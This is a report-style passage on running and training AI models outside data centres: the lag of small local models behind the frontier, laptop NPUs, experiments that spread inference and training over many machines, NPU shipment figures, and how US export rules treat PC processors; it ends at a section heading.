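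Good benchmark results do not guarantee useful work. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November 2026, runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, while the 594-billion-weight model in the same family needs data-centre hardware (Faisal, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code without editing any files (Botmonster Tech, *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?*, 2026).

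Programmers who use local models give mixed reports. Migdał (2026) calls Qwen 3.6 27B the first local model that makes sense as a general intelligence, though it made his MacBook very hot. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, has used a local agent almost daily for "small mundane tasks" and describes the results as "nothing really impressive" but helpful (quoted in Willison, 2026).

As far as the reports show, all of this work ran on GPUs. Botmonster Tech's speed figures for Inkling come from two RTX 3090 gaming cards, and Gerganov uses an Apple M2 Ultra or an RTX 5090. Microsoft now offers coding agents that run on the user's own machine with Qwen3.8-27B, but the speed chart in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) is also for an RTX 5090. The phone and laptop NPU tests described earlier only covered models of up to about 8 billion weights.

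Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how much worse an agent performs on a desktop than in a data centre. They ran the same open models on a server with eight H100 GPUs and on the 128-gigabyte Mac, which required smaller copies with fewer bits per weight. On 80 command-line tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 39.7% of the time on the server and 37.5% on the Mac. On 165 general-assistant tasks, the rates were 16.4% and 14.2%. These differences are within the margin of error, and the researchers call the experiment a sanity check. The Mac took about 11 times as long and used two to three times as much energy.

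Slow generation is a bigger problem for agents than for chat because agents write much more text. Epoch found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year and had reached 20,000 tokens for some of them. On the laptop from the earlier calculations, with 136 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, a 4-bit model with 27 billion weights could produce at most 9 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to finish a task would take three hours, compared with half a minute for a 300-token chat answer. A model that reads only 3 billion weights per token, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, could finish the same task in 20 minutes. Both task times leave out the time the agent spends reading files and web pages, which a fast NPU could reduce.

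### What a one-year lag means for regulation

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the gaming-GPU comparison that new frontier capabilities are "likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which complicates the options for regulators. If this is right, denying someone data-centre GPUs delays their use of any particular capability by about a year.

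The evidence on how soon small models reach a fixed level of ability is fairly good. A small model came within one point of o1's score on the science questions in about seven months, and the index scores for Qwen 3.5 Flash imply a lag of 10 to 12 months in 2026. Models of the same size also keep improving, as Qwen4 did over Qwen3.8. Epoch's method may overstate the lag a little, because it considered only models that fit entirely on one gaming card at 4 bits, and people with more memory or more heavily compressed models can run larger ones. Once someone has the weights, no company can monitor what they do with the model or refuse their requests, a risk that Saad-Falcon and colleagues also point out.

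The real lag may be longer than a year. In its 2026 study, Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot tune for. Leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the public one. Most people also own hardware much weaker than an RTX 5090. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that rising memory prices could slow the spread of larger models.

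The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. Alibaba has published the weights for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model but not for its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen4-Max.

None of Epoch's four measures tests a dangerous ability directly. A model that answers science questions as well as o1 did may not be able to carry out a long cyberattack, which depends more on agent work, where small models are less proven. A regulator worried about a specific ability would need to test small models for it rather than rely on an average lag.

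The importance of the lag depends on the rule's purpose. If a government wants to keep criminals from getting a certain level of help with cyberattacks, restricting chips can allow time to fix vulnerable software, but the restriction stops working once a good enough model fits on a gaming PC. If the government instead wants its own companies to stay ahead of a rival's, the restriction can remain useful after that point, because the most capable models keep improving while small models catch up with earlier ones.

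Chips also determine how much work a model can do. A criminal who needs one answer can wait for a laptop to produce it, but running thousands of agents at once requires far more hardware. By the earlier estimate, one fully loaded Rubin GPU produces as many tokens as about 3,900 laptops running the same 8-billion-weight model.

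## Experiments in spreading inference and training over many machines

There are three ways to spread AI work over many machines. Each machine can run its own copy of a small model, several machines can each hold part of a large model and work together to produce each answer, or many machines can train one model together. Engineers have tried all three on real hardware, though almost never on consumer NPUs.

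### A whole model on each machine

Laptops that each hold a whole model don't need to exchange data, so the main thing left to measure is how much work one laptop can do when several people use it at once.

*Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, 2026) reports tests of distributed inference on PCs with Intel's Lunar Lake processor. Venkatachalam works at Intel. With 16 short requests at once, the integrated GPU's total output on a small model rose from 36 to 176 tokens a second.

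The NPU gained from batching too, although its compiler rejected batched requests. The researchers got around this by placing different people's requests in positions meant for successive tokens of one text and blocking each request from reading the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, the NPU produced 3.6 tokens a second for one request and 11.5 in total for four. But 3.6 tokens a second is only about a tenth of the bandwidth limit calculated earlier for a similar laptop. The requests also share a fixed-size context window, so in a test with a smaller model and 16 requests, each had room for only 63 tokens.

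### One model split across several machines

*Petals* (2022), an early system for splitting models, let volunteers run large models together over the internet. Each volunteer's GPU held some of the layers and passed its results to the next volunteer. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) gives Petals' speed on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, as about one token a second.

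Later systems target homes and offices. *Prima.cpp* (2025) describes tests on four household devices, including a phone, connected by Wi-Fi with delays of 3 to 7 milliseconds. The tests used Llama models with 8 to 70 billion weights. Together, the devices had 37 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the largest model even at 4 bits per weight.

Berenbaum and Venkatachalam report the most detailed speed measurements. They split 4-bit models by layer across Intel PCs, and in these tests every PC used its integrated GPU. One setup had two laptops on ordinary Wi-Fi. Another had four PCs in Intel's cloud that exchanged messages through a relay server, with a round trip of about 32 milliseconds between PCs.

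| Model | Machines | Tokens/s for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | one laptop | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | two laptops | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | four PCs | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with speculative decoding | four PCs | 5.4 |

The 70-billion-weight model takes up about 36 gigabytes at 4 bits, more than any of the Lunar Lake PCs could hold. The bandwidth formula gives a maximum of 3.8 tokens a second for a laptop with the same memory speed and enough room for the whole model. Splitting the model across four PCs let it run at a bit under half that speed. Speculative decoding then tripled the speed. A model with 1 billion weights on the first PC predicted ten tokens at a time, and each pass through the four PCs confirmed about 7.5 tokens on average. The resulting speed is just above the 5 tokens a second that the researchers treat as the minimum for a conversation.

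The paper's headline result is less impressive. With speculative decoding and two users, the two laptops produced a total of 44 tokens a second from the 8-billion-weight model, 1.79 times the speed of one laptop with one user. Two laptops each running their own copy of the model would produce up to 49 without speculative decoding or exchanging data, so there is little reason to split a model that fits on one machine.

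The researchers also ran split models on an NPU, but with both parts on the same NPU. Splitting was still useful because an 8-billion-weight model would not fit on the NPU in one piece. However, with a model of about 9 billion weights, a part took roughly four times as long per token on the NPU as on the integrated GPU. The program that assigns parts to processors never chose the NPU when the goal was speed.

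### Why delay limits one user's speed

The two laptops took 61 milliseconds per token, of which GPU calculation took 42, software overhead took 13, and the Wi-Fi round trip took 6. The message was 16 kilobytes, which the network can transmit in under 0.2 milliseconds. The laptops spent most of the rest of the round trip waiting for a turn on the Wi-Fi channel and for the operating system to wake the receiving program.

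Sending less data therefore doesn't help. When Berenbaum and Venkatachalam halved the size of the messages, speed fell from 13.6 to 12.7 tokens a second. Cutting the messages to a quarter of their original size damaged the output. The model replied with a numbered list of Paris, London, Berlin and Rome when asked for the capital of France.

Extra delay, however, slows generation a lot. An artificial delay of 10 milliseconds per hop between the laptops cut the speed from 14.5 to 9.9 tokens a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds, typical of a connection between continents, cut it to 2.8. As in the earlier calculation, one user's request has to wait out the full delay for every token.

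Engineers can work around the network delay in two ways. Speculative decoding gets several tokens from each trip between machines. Serving several users at once lets a machine work on one user's token while another's is in transit, which raises total output but does not make any user's answer arrive sooner. With both methods and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the two laptops gave each of two users 5.6 tokens a second.

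Network traffic can still slow inference if the software sends more data than it needs to. In the first version, the last machine returned a score for each of the model's 128,256 possible tokens, about 500 kilobytes each time. Over the relay, two users of the 8-billion-weight model got a combined 2.8 tokens a second. When the machine returned only the best token and its probability, they got 22.9.

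### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic of training

Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges gradients after every step, which by the earlier estimate would take decades over home connections. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, and most training over the internet now builds on it. A round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
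2. Each site trains its copy on its own texts for many steps, without contacting the others. It ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
3. Each site calculates its total change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The sites exchange these changes, average them, and all make the same update: new θ = θ − α × (average of Δᵣ), where α is a fixed step size.

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average differs slightly from the model that joint training would have produced. But according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 local steps per exchange. For the 8-billion-weight example model, exchanging after every 500 steps would reduce the total exchange time from 76 years to about 56 days.

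Model quality falls as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computation as training in a single data centre to get the same result.

DiLoCo also does not solve the memory problem, because every site holds a full copy of the model and everything needed to train it. This takes 128 gigabytes for the example model, so in practice each site has been a server with several data-centre GPUs.

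### The largest runs so far

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, was the first large test of DiLoCo over the internet. The company Prime Intellect trained it in 2024 on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The servers trained separately for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates in 8-bit numbers for about 8 minutes.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest published training run completed over the internet. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join without permission. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round, and never more than 20. An automatic validator tested samples of their updates and chose which ones to use.

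The participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. The software sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each group of 4,096 numbers from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next update.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. That seems too short for the size of the updates. A compressed update uses 14 bits for one number in every 64, which comes to about 2 gigabytes. Each of the 20 participants has to download 19 of these, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. The participants may have had faster connections, or the limit may have applied to each GPU separately.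 Even at the reported speeds, the GPUs would have been computing for about 60% of the time.

The finished model is respectable but well behind the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test with four possible answers per question. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

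Both runs used data-centre GPUs. Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, was trained on hardware closer to what people have at home. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training took 40 days and used 500 billion tokens. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, added a few of its own.

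Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive parts, and each machine held one. The data passed between parts would normally overwhelm a home connection, as the earlier calculation showed, so Pluralis designed the model so that this data could shrink by a factor of about 100. Machines holding the same part occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

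Avraham and colleagues report 63% of the efficiency of training on H100s in a data centre, but at a small scale. They report 170,000 tokens a second and 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of pooled capacity, which implies a total capacity of about 40 quadrillion operations a second, or roughly what 40 H100s could supply.

The next table compares the runs with Grok 4, xAI's frontier model from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet up to December 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the computation used for models like Grok 4. That puts Grok 4 at around 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The totals for Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B come from the rule of six operations per weight per token.

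| Run | Weights | Tokens | Hardware | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 1/10,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/23,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 17 groups of at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,300 |

Even small organisations now train on a larger scale. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that about ten people at Open Athena started in August 2026. The model uses 23 billion weights per token and should train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

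None of the three internet runs is reported to have used consumer NPUs. Computers with NPUs might have enough memory for an approach like Pluralis's, because a seventh of its model is about 1.2 billion weights, and training those takes roughly 20 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. But each machine also has to calculate gradients, and the software supplied with NPUs generally doesn't do that.

### How far training over the internet could grow

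Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only two methods for saving bandwidth, and several others could be combined with them. Epoch calculated that sending fewer bits per number and only a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times as large. The later training of Covenant-72B, which is about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, supports this. However, nobody has tested all the methods together, and most of them reduce quality somewhat.

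Finding enough computers is harder. The computation used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether the trends can hold, Epoch looked at two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 100 days, a network of that size could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a frontier model of the GPT-4 generation. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

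Epoch concludes from these examples that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and keep growing fast for another three to six years. It does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. A frontier company has little reason to join one, since it can afford a data centre that does the same work more efficiently.

Training spread over many machines may be starting from a smaller scale than one of Epoch's comparisons suggests. Epoch puts the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times below a frontier data centre. But according to the run's published settings, 17 participants each processed 393,000 tokens per step and completed 30 steps in about 21 minutes. That works out to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which would put the network over 4,000 times below a frontier data centre.

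The experiments described so far involve volunteers and small companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these groups from large companies that spread one run over several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that the large companies' motive is electricity, and gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A run spread over several sites would still use training accelerators in very large buildings, which affects whether regulators can detect it.

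### Reinforcement learning

So far "training" has meant pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers of reasoning models then add reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so separate machines can do it without exchanging gradients.

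Prime Intellect tested this with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). The company started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained it on 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming. In each round, volunteers' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A central cluster that the company trusted calculated the gradients, updated the weights and sent them to the volunteers through relay servers.

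Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, but this didn't hold up the work because the volunteers' machines kept generating answers with an older version of the model while the cluster trained. In a trial with a much smaller model, training on answers from versions up to four steps old worked as well as training on answers from the current version. According to the team, the finished model did better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming.

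The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, or over 80% of the total. This was partly because the team threw away every set of answers that were all correct or all wrong, since the model can't learn from a set with no differences. Each training step therefore needed more inference.

Training and inference are therefore less distinct than they were, because a chip that is only good for inference can help train a model. A count of the operations in the training cluster would miss most of the computation, though the cluster is still needed to turn the practice answers into new weights. INTELLECT-2 also started from a finished model that someone else had already pretrained. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setup for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

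INTELLECT-2's volunteers used GPUs. Jaghouar and colleagues write that consumer GPUs are good enough, though at 16 bits the weights nearly fill two 32-gigabyte cards. Contributing with a laptop's NPU would have been hard. Most laptops lack the memory for 62 gigabytes of weights, and downloading each new version over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take over 80 minutes, while a training step took about 22. Quantizing the model would solve the memory problem, but the system checks volunteers' work for signs of altered weights and can detect quantized copies. A project with a smaller model and checks that allow for quantization could avoid these obstacles.

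## How many NPUs there are and what they are used for

Each market research firm has its own definition of an "AI PC". Gartner defines it as a PC with a built-in NPU. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that manufacturers would ship 77.8 million AI PCs that year, or 31% of all PCs, up from 15.6% in 2024. It forecast 143 million for 2026, or 55%.

Such forecasts have been wrong before. Gartner (2024) expected AI PCs to reach 43% of shipments in 2025, but growth was slower, which Gartner attributed a year later to tariffs and cautious buyers. The firms also define AI PCs differently. Counterpoint Research sorts AI laptops into three classes by performance and efficiency, and forecast that "AI-advanced" PCs would make up about 59% of shipments in 2026. That is more than Gartner expected for all PCs with an NPU, although Counterpoint's label appears to exclude the most basic of these.

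The PC market then shrank. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 62.7 million PCs of all kinds, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier. Omdia's *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026) puts them at 58.1 million. The two counts differ by about 8%, but both show a fall of about a fifth. Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a similar fall and forecasts a 27% drop in the fourth quarter.

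Manufacturers will have shipped roughly 235 million PCs with NPUs, or AI PCs, from 2024 through 2026 if Gartner's forecast holds in a shrinking market. Gartner's 2025 figures imply a market of about 250 million PCs a year, including about 39 million AI PCs in 2024 and 78 million in 2025. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that IDC expects PC shipments to fall about 14% over the whole year. If AI PCs still make up Gartner's 55% share of that smaller market, manufacturers will ship about 118 million of them in 2026. The three-year total leaves out the Macs with Apple's own chips that were on sale before 2024. It includes some PCs that nobody has bought yet, because Gartner and IDC count deliveries to shops and distributors, which stocked up heavily in early 2026.

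Far more phones than PCs have NPUs. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, and every new model since September 2017 has had a Neural Engine, so iPhones alone must outnumber AI PCs several times over. Android phones are harder to count because some cheaper ones run neural networks on a signal processor that the manufacturer may or may not call an NPU.

### Current ratings

The table gives the advertised peak rates of recent laptop NPUs. Most come from *RTX 5080 1,334 TOPS, NPU보다 24배지만 정밀도 각주 없어 비교 어렵다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report that collects manufacturers' figures. The rating for Panther Lake, which Intel sells as Core Ultra Series 3, comes from SCC's datasheet.

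| Processor | NPU rating |
|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite and X2 Plus | 80 TOPS |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | up to 55 TOPS |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3 (Panther Lake) | 50 TOPS |
| Intel Core Ultra 7 256V and 258V (Lunar Lake) | up to 47 TOPS |
| Intel Core Ultra 5 226V and 228V (Lunar Lake) | 40 TOPS |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285H | 13 TOPS |
| Apple M6 | not disclosed |

Apple announced the M6 in August 2026 with two 16-core Neural Engines. Apple says their peak performance is up to twice that of the previous generation. The M6's memory delivers up to 170 gigabytes a second, which would limit the 4-gigabyte example model to about 42 tokens a second.

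An "AI PC" can have a very slow NPU. The 285H meets Gartner's definition, but its NPU is rated at about a third of what Microsoft required for a Copilot+ PC and a sixth of Qualcomm's rating.

### What uses the NPU

Most NPU tasks are small and run in the background. 송 lists noise removal on calls, live captions, webcam effects (called Windows Studio Effects in Windows) and the small language models behind on-device assistants. If the NPU's software does not support one of a model's layers, the model runs on the CPU or GPU instead.

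Microsoft describes Windows features as using the device, the cloud or both, according to *Snapdragon X2 shows where Microsoft's Windows 11 AI strategy is heading* (Huculak, 2026). Simple or private tasks can stay on the laptop while harder ones go to a data centre, so Microsoft does not expect the NPU to replace its servers. Huculak also reports Microsoft's claim that the NPU in its new Surface computers runs AI models up to 95% faster than the previous one, based on a single benchmark, Procyon.

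People who run language models at home mostly don't use the NPU. MLX does not support it, and the version of llama.cpp that Cai and colleagues tested did not use the NPU's matrix unit. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs with friendlier interfaces, were developed around llama.cpp and MLX, so they also usually run models on the GPU or CPU. Microsoft's Foundry Local is more likely to use the NPU because it can select a version of a model compiled for it.

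Sales figures are therefore weak evidence of demand for NPUs. TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026) reports that customers bought AI PCs because they needed new computers, which happened to include an NPU. Dell has admitted that AI alone is not enough to sell a PC.

### The end of the Copilot+ name

In September 2026 Microsoft stopped calling its new Surface computers Copilot+ PCs, though the head of the Surface division said they still support every Copilot+ feature (Bowden, 2026, *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*). Qualcomm confirmed the change, and other PC makers have also been dropping the label.

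*Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years* (Morales, 2026) reports that the new devices still meet the old requirements, and Huculak adds that the 40-TOPS standard remains in place. A count based on the Copilot+ label would now miss machines that are as capable as the ones it used to include.

Copilot+ PCs originally needed at least 16 gigabytes of memory, but TechSpot notes that Microsoft's refreshed Surface range includes models with only 8. It attributes this partly to the shortage of memory chips.

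### The memory shortage

Data centre operators and laptop makers compete for memory from the same manufacturers. According to Android Authority's December report, IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the available capacity. PC makers anticipated the price rises and bought early, so shipments held up in the first half of 2026 and then collapsed. IDC expects some promotions as shops clear their stock, but no return to the prices of a year ago.

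Having less memory limits a laptop's local AI more than having a slower NPU. By the earlier formula, a 16-gigabyte laptop has room for a 4-bit model with about 15 billion weights, but an 8-gigabyte laptop has no room for one. Its owner might fit a model with 2 or 3 billion weights by closing every other program, but a faster NPU would not make room for a larger model.

Expensive computers are still getting more memory. 송 reports that AMD's Halo platform supports up to 192 gigabytes, of which the GPU can use 160. That is enough for a 4-bit model with about 290 billion weights, but the memory goes to the GPU, not the NPU. The shortage is therefore likely to widen the gap between the few people who can run a large model at home and the many who own an NPU.

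### A hundred million PCs

A large number of small chips adds up to an impressive total. Suppose 100 million PCs each have a 50-TOPS NPU. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 1,979 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, so

100 million × 50 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.5 million H100s

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares data-centre chips this way, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's to get "H100-equivalents". The database notes that real performance can differ from the specifications.

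| What is counted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 100 million PCs at 50 TOPS | 2.5 million |
| Data-centre AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Those probably in operation at that time | about 16 million |
| Google's TPUs shipped by Broadcom in one quarter of 2026 | 2 million |
| More than 60 large data centres, July 2026 | about 12 million |

The two worldwide totals are estimates by Epoch AI. By these estimates, the PCs' combined capacity would equal about a sixth of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. But data centres are growing much faster than the stock of PCs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. The Broadcom figure, from Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, means that this one supplier delivered about 800,000 chips in three months, with as much computing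 capacity as 80 million such PCs.

The last row comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which describes those sites as about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That would make the world total about 44 million H100-equivalents and the PCs' share 6%. The total is uncertain because some of the 60 sites were still under construction.

Even the 6% figure overstates what the PCs can do, because memory bandwidth, not peak arithmetic, limits them when they generate text. Together they have about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth of 2.5 million H100s, but each PC uses its bandwidth to reread the weights for only one person. With the 8-billion-weight example model and conversations of 1,000 tokens, a PC with 136 gigabytes a second of bandwidth could produce at most 33 tokens a second, so all 100 million could produce at most 3.3 billion. By the same formulas, one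 H100 serving 148 people at once could produce about 21,000 tokens a second. About 155,000 H100s could therefore match the PCs, a sixteenth of the 2.5 million needed to match their peak arithmetic.

Real NPUs do worse than that. In Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's test, an Intel laptop's NPU produced 3.6 tokens a second from a model of this size. Counting operations also hides differences among data-centre chips. Epoch AI has an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, and by that measure the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

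PCs are also asleep, unplugged or in use for much of the day. If each were plugged in and free for six hours a day, the average capacity would fall from 2.5 million H100-equivalents to about 630,000, before accounting for bandwidth.

Home networks are too slow to combine the PCs for ordinary training, because each exchange of gradients would take about 43 minutes. A data centre avoids this problem by having all its chips at a single site. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. If that pace has held, the largest now has about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, as much peak arithmetic as 50 million of the PCs.

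The PCs also belong to millions of different people. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and any of them can assign a whole building to one job. An inspector could visit 60 data centres but not 100 million homes, and anyone who wanted to combine the PCs would also struggle to reach that many owners. The volunteer network Folding@home peaked at only about a two-thousandth of the PCs' theoretical total computing power, though the two figures count different kinds of arithmetic. Microsoft or Apple could reach far more machines with a software update, but this would use their customers' electricity and battery life for someone else's work.

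## What export rules say about processors with NPUs

US exporters need a licence to send a data-centre GPU to China, but not an ordinary laptop. The rules cover neural processors by name but exempt most chips that aren't made for data centres. The exemption has an upper limit on computing power, and today's PC processors are well below it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and keeps a list of goods that may need a licence. Two entries on the list matter for PC processors. Entry 3A090 covers chips powerful enough for large-scale AI. Entry 3A991.p covers a much wider range of chips but restricts them far less.

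### Total processing performance

Entry 3A090 ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP). BIS (2025) gives the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over every processing unit on the chip

MacTOPS is a peak rate like TOPS, but it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation, so TPP is normally the advertised TOPS multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that reaches 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that reaches 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, its TPP is the highest result, excluding any extra speed from skipping weights that are zero.

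The table applies the formula to chips from earlier sections.

| Chip | Peak rate, 8-bit numbers | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Panther Lake, NPU only | 50 TOPS | 400 |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, NPU only | 80 TOPS | 640 |
| Panther Lake, NPU and integrated GPU | 170 TOPS | 1,360 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 838 TOPS | 6,704 |
| H100 data-centre GPU | 1,979 TOPS | 15,832 |

The NPU accounts for less than a third of Panther Lake's total, which would be slightly higher if it included the CPU cores. Panther Lake consists of several pieces of silicon in one package, and the table treats the package as one chip.

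### Which chips need a licence

If BIS limited only TPP, companies could get around the limit by using more chips that are each small enough to stay under it. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

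| TPP | Performance density | Chip for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1,600 | any | not covered | not covered |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 or more | covered | exempt |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 or more | covered | exempt |
| 4,800 or more | any | covered | covered, but an exception may apply |

The last column comes from Note 2 to the entry, which exempts chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Panther Lake doesn't need this exemption because its TPP is below 1,600, but a larger PC processor might. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres would have a density of 8. It would be exempt if sold for laptops but would need a licence if sold for servers.

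A computer isn't controlled just because it contains a chip that Note 2 exempts. The RTX 5090 is too powerful for the exemption, even though Nvidia sells it for games. Exporters may still be able to ship it without an individual licence if they meet the conditions of a licence exception.

The exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets a chip, not on what the buyer does with it. The limit also applies to each chip separately. Twelve Panther Lake processors together have slightly more TPP than one H100, but no order, however large, would bring them under 3A090.

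### What has changed since 2023

The thresholds date from October 2023. BIS's first version, a year earlier, covered only chips that also had very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but could still train large models. BIS (2023) then replaced the original test with the simpler one summarised in the table.

The October 2023 text is no longer complete. BIS has since added high-bandwidth memory to the entry, along with a presumption about chips that foundries make for other companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. Its summary lists no change to the performance thresholds.

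The same rule restores the requirement for three groups of countries that raise security concerns for the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One of them, Country Group D:5, contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the requirement applies to companies headquartered in those places wherever they operate, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by taking delivery elsewhere.

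### The lighter entry

Entry 3A991.p starts at 8 TOPS, so it is broad enough to cover nearly every new PC processor. Even the 13-TOPS NPU in Intel's Core Ultra 9 285H exceeds that threshold without counting the GPU. The entry also lists CPUs, which 3A090 does not.

BIS controls these chips for anti-terrorism reasons, and the controls affect few ordinary buyers. A shop or university in China can normally import the chips without a licence. Exporters need a licence to ship them to embargoed destinations such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to Russia and Belarus. They also need one to supply military users in China and many companies on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Supplying a Chinese supercomputer project can also require a licence, even if each chip is ordinary.

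The rules make exceptions even for some embargoed countries. In 2023 BIS made chips under this entry, and computers under a related one, eligible for an existing exception for consumer communication devices. That exception allows some phones and personal computers to be exported to Cuba, for example.

Many processors include encryption circuits, which may put them under entry 5A992 instead. That entry also carries anti-terrorism controls, with stricter controls for chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds.

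### When PC chips might reach 4,800

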